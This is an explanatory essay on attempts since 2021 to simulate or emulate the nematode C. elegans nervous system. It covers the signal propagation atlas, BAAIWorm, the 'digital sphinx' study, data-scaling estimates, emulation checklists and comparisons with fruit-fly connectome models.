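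The worm's wireless network could, in principle, be much larger. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) mapped which neurons could signal to each other with peptides. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025), the average neuron in that map has more peptide connections than synaptic ones. The map doesn't show how many of these connections a worm is using at any given moment. The neuron type AVD was among the 25 best-connected in an early version of the map and also appeared often among the 53 pairs.

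The atlas predicted spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. The team recorded immobilised worms that lacked the light-sensitive proteins and worked out which neurons tended to be active together. Synapse counts predicted these correlations badly, the wiring model did somewhat better, and simulations based on the kernels did best, especially when the researchers drove the simulated brain from six chosen neurons.

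"Spontaneous" may be the wrong word for this activity. The worms showed very little of it under the usual imaging light, so the team made the light seven times brighter. Leifer's CV lists a 2024 paper from the same laboratory titled *Light evokes stereotyped global brain dynamics in C. elegans*, so the light may have caused some of the activity the kernels predicted. The kernels still predicted activity in the same recordings better than the wiring model did.

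### How close this comes to an emulation

The LessWrong users gwern and Regex commented on the work in July and August 2023, before *Nature* published it, and gwern quoted Dalrymple's judgement that Leifer was "almost there". Dalrymple and gwern cited the abstract of a conference talk, *A functional connectivity atlas of C. elegans measured by neural activation*. The abstract covers 10,438 pairs, fewer than half the final number, but the team could already simulate activity in the worm's brain from kernels alone.

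With the atlas, Leifer had already produced the kind of publication that Dalrymple could not find in 2021. But Nemaload aimed to upload worms, and the atlas is a long way from that.

The recordings cover only the head, which leaves out 114 of the 302 neurons, including most of the motor neurons that drive crawling. The worms also could not crawl while being recorded. Even when free to crawl, worms of this strain move at about 0.02 millimetres a second after taking the drug that switches on the light-sensitive proteins, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Randi and colleagues warn that signals may also travel differently in this strain.

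The atlas also doesn't describe any particular worm. Each animal received one stimulation every 30 seconds for 40 minutes, or at most 80, too few to cover 188 neurons even once. The team therefore had to pool its results, which averages out the differences between worms. Responses to the same stimulation varied between trials and between animals, sometimes even in sign. The team suggests several causes, including learning, chemical modulation, the worm's internal state and differences in wiring. Someone modeling a typical worm can treat this variation as noise, but an upload has to capture some of it. Because the atlas has only one set of kernels, it could not pass Kaufman's test for what individual worms have learned.

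Learning is also missing because the kernels are fixed, with no rule for how experience changes them. Simulations built on them produce neural activity but no behaviour, since they have no muscles or body. The simulations also can't be trusted when several neurons are active at once, because the team stimulated only one at a time. In a real brain, the effect of two neurons together may not be the sum of their separate effects.

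A model that runs on the kernels is therefore a simulation, not an emulation in the sense used earlier, because it reproduces the responses without the routes the signals took. The atlas is more useful as data for building a better model. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that recordings of undisturbed activity are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, and that the field needs measurements from targeted stimulation. The atlas provides these measurements for most of the worm's head.

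### Does the wiring predict activity after all?

Leifer's laboratory has since examined the mismatch between wiring and signals in two ways, with results that seem at first to conflict.

*Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) compared the overall organisation of the two maps. An algorithm sorted the 188 head neurons into communities with similar patterns of connection, producing 20 communities from the wiring but only six from the signals. The overlap between the two groupings scored 0.105, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the overlap expected by chance. The one clear exception was the pharynx, whose neurons form their own community in both maps, probably because only two synaptic connections link them to the rest of the brain.

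The best-connected neurons differed too. Both maps have a rich club, a group of hubs that connect heavily to one another. Only AVEL and AVER, a left-right pair of neurons involved in crawling backwards, belong to both clubs. So a researcher who used the wiring to identify the worm's most influential neurons would mostly pick the wrong ones.

These comparisons don't depend on a model of how neurons work, but they do depend on the threshold for counting two neurons as connected. In the wiring map, two neurons are connected if anatomists found even one synapse between them in any of four worms, while the signalling map includes only responses that passed the strict test. As a result, the wiring map has 3,250 connections and the signalling map has 1,151. Dvali and colleagues reran the analysis with thresholds that gave both maps the same density. The wiring map still had more communities, and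 the pharynx still stood out.

In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about the wiring. They built a fairly simple model in which each neuron's activity depends on a weighted sum of the other neurons' activity, plus noise. They allowed nonzero weights only where the connectome has a synapse. They fitted the size of those weights to recordings made during stimulation, then tested the model on recordings from other worms.

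The model predicted responses 92% as well as one set of measurements predicted another. It succeeded even for pairs of neurons with no direct connection, by passing signals through several neurons in turn. The model did much worse when the researchers shuffled the connectome but kept the same number of connections, and no better when they allowed connections that are not in the connectome.

The 92% is a share of what any model could predict given how much the responses vary, so the model could reach it and still be wrong about many individual responses. It is also hard to compare with the negative $R^2$ of 2023, which measured something else. But the test with the shuffled connectome is strong evidence that the worm's actual wiring matters. Since the 2023 team had also tried adjusting the weights, much of the disagreement it found probably came from its model rather than the connectome.

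The two results are compatible because an effective connection between two neurons can span several wires. If signals routinely pass through several neurons, a map of which neurons affect each other will look quite unlike a map of which ones touch, even if every signal stays on the wires. Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires". Creamer added that extrasynaptic signalling may still be very important for particular connections, as it appears to be for RID, and that variation between animals could be hiding more of it.

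Anatomy is still a poor predictor of how signals travel when modellers have to guess the weights from synapse counts and genes, but not when they can fit the weights to measured activity. Kaufman's 2014 account of the missing weights would lead one to expect roughly this.

Good predictions don't guarantee that the fitted weights match those in the worm. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine who wasn't involved in the work, told The Transmitter that people can't tell where the model's causality comes from. He suggested testing it on a part of the brain that biologists already understand fairly well, such as the sensory system. Other modellers have begun to check their own models against the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025), for example, compares simulated and measured responses for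 a core group of neurons that control crawling.

Leifer's laboratory plans to track neuropeptides directly, using optical sensors that show where they go after a neuron fires. It also wants to put worms into a particular state, such as hunger, and see how the signals change. If differences in state account for much of the variation between worms, modellers will have a better idea of how much learning could explain.

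## Computer models of the worm since 2021

Steven Flavell's laboratory at MIT recorded worms that were free to crawl, unlike those used for the signal propagation atlas. In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023) followed about 60 worms for around 16 minutes each. They imaged about 150 neurons in each worm's head 1.7 times a second while filming its movements. They identified the neurons and built a statistical model of how each one's activity relates to the worm's behavior. For some neurons this relationship changed with the worm's internal state, so a model fitted to a worm in one state may fail in another.

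Atanas and colleagues recorded neurons without activating them one by one, so their recordings complement the atlas rather than replace it. Their statistical model also predicts neural activity from behaviour, while a simulated worm has to produce behaviour from neural activity.

*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model that infers a worm's behavioural state from its neural activity, then generates the postures that go with that state. Each experiment records only some of the neurons, so the researchers simplified the problem by not trying to model them all. The model needs a recording from a real worm's brain to predict movement, so it can substitute for the worm's body but not its nervous system.

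### BAAIWorm

The most ambitious attempt to simulate both the nervous system and the body is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. They took cell shapes and a three-dimensional body from OpenWorm and added feedback from the body to the neurons, which OpenWorm's working model lacks. The simulated worm senses a chemical, its neurons drive 96 muscles, and the muscles bend a soft body that pushes against a simplified fluid. As the worm moves, the chemical signal reaching its neurons changes. The worm travels towards the chemical in a zigzag, as real worms do, and the body simulation runs in real time at 30 frames a second.

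BAAIWorm models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, and each is far more detailed than the on-off units in Kaufman's formula. The modellers divided every cell into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long and gave the cells 14 types of ion channel, the pores that let electric current through the membrane. They checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings from real cells. For the rest, they grouped neurons by function and derived the settings from those groups.

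Nobody had measured the strengths of the synapses, so Zhao and colleagues used an optimiser to find values that made the network's activity resemble recordings from real worms. The optimiser was not constrained by what biologists know about which transmitter each neuron uses. The modellers then compared the correlations between pairs of neurons in the model with those in the worm. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the mean squared error was 0.076. This is a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is a moderate fit. Because the model was fitted to such recordings, the figure is weak evidence that it would predict new ones.

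When Zhao and colleagues removed the model's synapses, its gap junctions or the branches of its neurons, activity across the network broke down and the worm moved forward less well. The model's behavior therefore depends on its wiring, but the test can't show that the wiring plays the same role in the animal. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of large brain models, describes BAAIWorm as a model of one "specific behavioral regime" and not a digital twin of the whole nervous system. That seems right. BAAIWorm is the best worm simulation so far, but some of its inner workings are guesses rather than measurements.

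### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) tested how much realistic movement should count as evidence that a worm simulation is accurate. They built an impossible animal by connecting a simulation of the *C. elegans* connectome to a physically realistic model of a fruit fly's body. Sensors in the fly's legs sent signals to the worm's neurons, and an artificial neural network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the legs. The researchers trained this network with deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to earn a higher score. The score depended on how closely the legs followed the movements of real flies.

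The fly walked very realistically, but a worm has no legs and its wiring didn't evolve to control them, so the walking can't be evidence that the model captured how either animal works. The leg sensors seem to have driven the worm's neurons in time with the steps, which gave the motor neurons a rhythm that the translator learned to turn into walking. If so, the worm's brain only had to pass on some information about where the legs were.

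Lifelike movement is good evidence for an emulation only if a wrong brain would be unlikely to produce it. The sphinx has a completely wrong brain and still walks because training compensated for it. The more of a model is set by training, the less its behaviour reveals about the rest.

Unlike the sphinx, BAAIWorm combines a worm's wiring with a worm's body, and its builders compared its neural activity with real recordings, a test that wouldn't make sense for the sphinx. But the zigzag movement adds little to that comparison. The damage tests don't settle the matter either. The sphinx's translator was trained on one particular network, so the sphinx would presumably stumble too if someone deleted synapses from that network. OpenWorm's design document, *DD002*, defines success as a 15% match with real crawling, but how much that match proves depends on how much tuning it took.

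The journal *eLife* published the sphinx paper in August 2026 with a joint assessment by its editor and reviewers. They rated the finding "valuable", the fourth-highest of five grades of significance, and the evidence "solid", the fourth-highest of six grades of strength. They wrote that the result "demands the attention" of people who simulate connectomes, but asked for more extensive analyses, a better description of the methods and a discussion of the deeper difficulties of modelling brains. These requests are reasonable but hardly affect the paper's main point, which requires only one working counterexample.

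### How many worms would it take?

Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues (2024) left behaviour out and tried only to predict the worm's neural activity. For *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, they pooled eight public datasets covering 284 worms, 103 of them from Leifer's laboratory. Some of the worms were crawling, and others were immobilised or asleep. The researchers trained several kinds of artificial neural network to predict each recorded neuron's activity one step, or two thirds of a second, ahead. They did not build the connectome or any other biology into the networks, so even a perfect network would be a simulation of the worm's neural activity and not an emulation.

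Neural activity changes little in two thirds of a second, so simply repeating the present value predicts the next one well. Only recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, clearly beat this baseline. To predict further ahead, the researchers fed each prediction back in as the next input. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the predictions are useful for 20 to 30 steps, or up to about 20 seconds. Simeon and colleagues write that their results "fall short" of long-range prediction.

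More data did help. For the best type of network, Simeon and colleagues found a slope of −0.65 between the amount of data and the error. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a power law, in which the error $E$ depends on the amount of data $D$ as

$$E \propto D^{-0.65}$$

Doubling the data then divides the error by $2^{0.65}$, or about 1.57. They use this to estimate what it would take to predict 180 steps, or two minutes, instead of 20. That is nine times as far. If the range grows in proportion as the error shrinks, the error has to fall by a factor of nine, and the data must grow by

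$$9^{1/0.65} \approx 29$$

They round this to 30 times and arrive at roughly 8,400 worms. At 16 minutes a worm, that would take about 2,200 hours of recording, which is a lot for one laboratory but not absurd for a large project.

The estimate is sensitive to its starting point and even more sensitive to the slope. If the networks can already manage 30 steps, the same calculation gives about 4,500 worms. With a slope of −0.40, the figure for the worst type of network, it gives about 69,000.

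The slope also may not hold beyond 284 worms. Simeon and colleagues trained on the first half of each recording and tested on the second half of all 284. A network trained on ten worms was therefore tested on 274 that weren't in its training data, while a network trained on all 284 had been trained on the first half of every test recording. Adding worms also added neurons missing from the earlier recordings, since a typical recording identified well under half of the worm's 302 neurons. Part of the improvement may have come from filling these gaps, and more worms would help less once they are filled. More worms also can't reduce the error below the noise in the recordings.

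The link between error and range is the weakest part of the estimate. In many systems, a small error grows by some percentage at each step. If it grew by 10%, to take an invented figure, starting with an error nine times smaller would add only about 23 steps, because $1.1^{23}$ is about 9. The range would go from 20 steps to 43, not 180. Nobody has shown which of these patterns the worm follows. The 8,400 figure is a good reason to record many more worms, but it would be a mistake to plan around it.

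Even if the networks' two-minute predictions succeeded, the networks would still not model what the worm senses or how it moves. If a worm met food halfway through the two minutes, its response could not be predicted from its earlier neural activity.

### The verdict of 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues tried to settle what counts as an emulation with a checklist. They grade a model on how accurately it reproduces the wiring, what share of the neurons it includes, how many cell types it distinguishes, whether its connections can change, how detailed each neuron is, how many chemical signalling systems it has and how finely it divides time. A model must meet a minimum standard on each to count as a "minimal brain emulation", and must also include at least 90% of the animal's neurons to count as a *whole* brain emulation. BAAIWorm includes only 45%.

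The checklist, like any minimum standard for emulating the worm, is partly a guess, as its writers largely admit. They call it an open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs. A model could miss one of the requirements and still reproduce everything that matters, or meet them all and get the worm wrong. The checklist is still useful as a list of what is missing.

Their report found clear gaps in work on the worm. The best recordings cover roughly half of the nervous system at once, and nobody has a large dataset covering 90%. Models predict activity for only seconds. No simulation accounts for neuropeptides, though the worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them. Simulations built on the atlas's kernels are a partial exception, because a kernel measured in a normal worm includes any effect the peptides had, without identifying it. The report is more positive about the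 tools and says the field is only now beginning to collect the data it needs.

Computing power is not one of the gaps. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) ran OpenWorm-derived models, the largest with all 302 neurons, on one of Intel's experimental brain-inspired chips. The chip finished 514 to 1,211 times faster than the usual software, but they checked the results only against that software, not against living worms. Running an unverified model faster does not bring an emulation closer, though it would help anyone who needs to try out millions of settings.

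### Measuring every neuron

Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, propose working out how the output of every neuron and muscle cell in the worm depends on its inputs, instead of guessing the settings. The paper's many co-authors include Flavell, Simeon and Skuhersky. They compare the worm to a microprocessor, which engineers can simulate because they know this rule for each transistor. Each cell's rule, which they call its input-output function, would cover the effects of neuropeptides as well as synapses and would depend on the animal's state.

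They argue that nobody can learn these rules just by watching neurons, since two neurons can be active together because a third drives both. Researchers therefore have to activate a neuron's inputs themselves, separately and in combination, while recording its output. This is a more demanding version of Nemaload's plan, and it goes beyond the atlas, whose makers activated one neuron at a time.

The proposed experiments would take a long time because they involve stimulating neurons in combination. The worm's 302 neurons form 45,451 pairs. At the atlas's rate of one stimulation every 30 seconds, activating each pair once would take about 380 hours. Activating each of the 4.5 million groups of three would take more than four years of continuous work. A real project would skip most of these combinations, because each neuron receives input from only some of the others, but it would have to repeat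 the rest many times and in different states. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the proposal assumes thousands of hours of experiments.

No single worm could survive all this, so Haspel and colleagues would pool results from many animals, reasoning that each neuron has largely the same role in every worm. The evidence for that is mixed. Zanichelli and colleagues call worms highly stereotyped, but also cite findings that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Haspel and colleagues would handle the differences by measuring how much each rule varies and drawing a new set of values for every simulated worm. This would produce a population of plausible worms, which could be an excellent emulation but not an upload, because none of them would be a copy of an actual worm.

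Their standard for success requires the model to reproduce the worm's behaviour, and how much that behaviour varies, across a range of conditions, stimuli and disturbances. This is stricter than requiring lifelike crawling, and it would be much harder for a sphinx to meet, as long as the model-builders don't know the disturbances in advance.

So far nobody seems to have paid for the project. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that its proposers had published no budget or funding plan, and that no research organisation was dedicated to emulating the worm. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* argues for the project again, saying that existing datasets are too small for a whole-worm model and hard to combine because they come from different worms. It calls for several kinds of experiment on each of many worms, but mentions no funder.

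A related proposal would make some of these measurements unnecessary. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) propose training software to estimate how strong each synapse is and how each part of a neuron behaves, using a detailed image of preserved nervous tissue that shows which molecules are where. The software would learn from tissue that researchers had tested alive and then imaged, and after training it would need only the image.

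This proposal comes closer to what an upload requires than any other work described here, because the image would come from one particular animal and might preserve what that animal had learned. Kording and colleagues suggest the worm as a test on a whole organism, though they name the retina first, as Hayworth did in 2011. They say the paired data needed for training do not exist yet. Like Dalrymple, they think the work does not suit the incentives of single laboratories, and call for an institute, a consortium or a company to do it.

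### Does the fly replace the worm?

Modellers had some striking successes with the fruit fly while progress on the worm lagged. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of the adult fly's brain with 127,400 neurons, more than 400 times as many as the worm has. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that they gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses times a single constant, which they found by trial and error. Despite this simplicity, the model predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond, according to a report that Shiu co-wrote with Zanichelli and others.

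The 2026 release of a connectome that includes the fly's nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, prompted many online demonstrations in which people connected the fly's wiring to robots and video games. Some described these virtual animals as emulations or uploads, but Mineault says "we have not uploaded flies". The maker of one demonstration, in which a fly appears to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, said it was overtrained on a single song and failed on others. Other projects train a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and Mineault considers the connectome "beside the point" in those. As with the sphinx, the behaviour may come from the training rather than the wiring. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) used no training, according to its title. If so, its fly's behaviour is better evidence about the wiring than anything a trained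 controller does.

The fly results fall short of an emulated fly, but they weaken the argument that larger brains are hopeless because the worm has been so difficult. That argument assumes that difficulty rises with the number of neurons. Shiu's simple modelling method made useful predictions about the fly, while a similar one did badly on the worm in Leifer's laboratory. The two tests measured different things, so this is only suggestive. The worm might well be harder to model for its size, because such models are poorly suited to neurons whose activity varies smoothly and to signals sent outside synapses.

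It is still easier to check whether a model is right in the worm than in the fly. Haspel and colleagues point out that nobody can yet record all of a fly's neurons and identify each one, or stimulate every cell type in turn while recording the whole brain. A fly model can get feeding and grooming right and still be wrong about thousands of neurons that nobody has observed. Modellers can already compare their predictions for the worm's head with the atlas.
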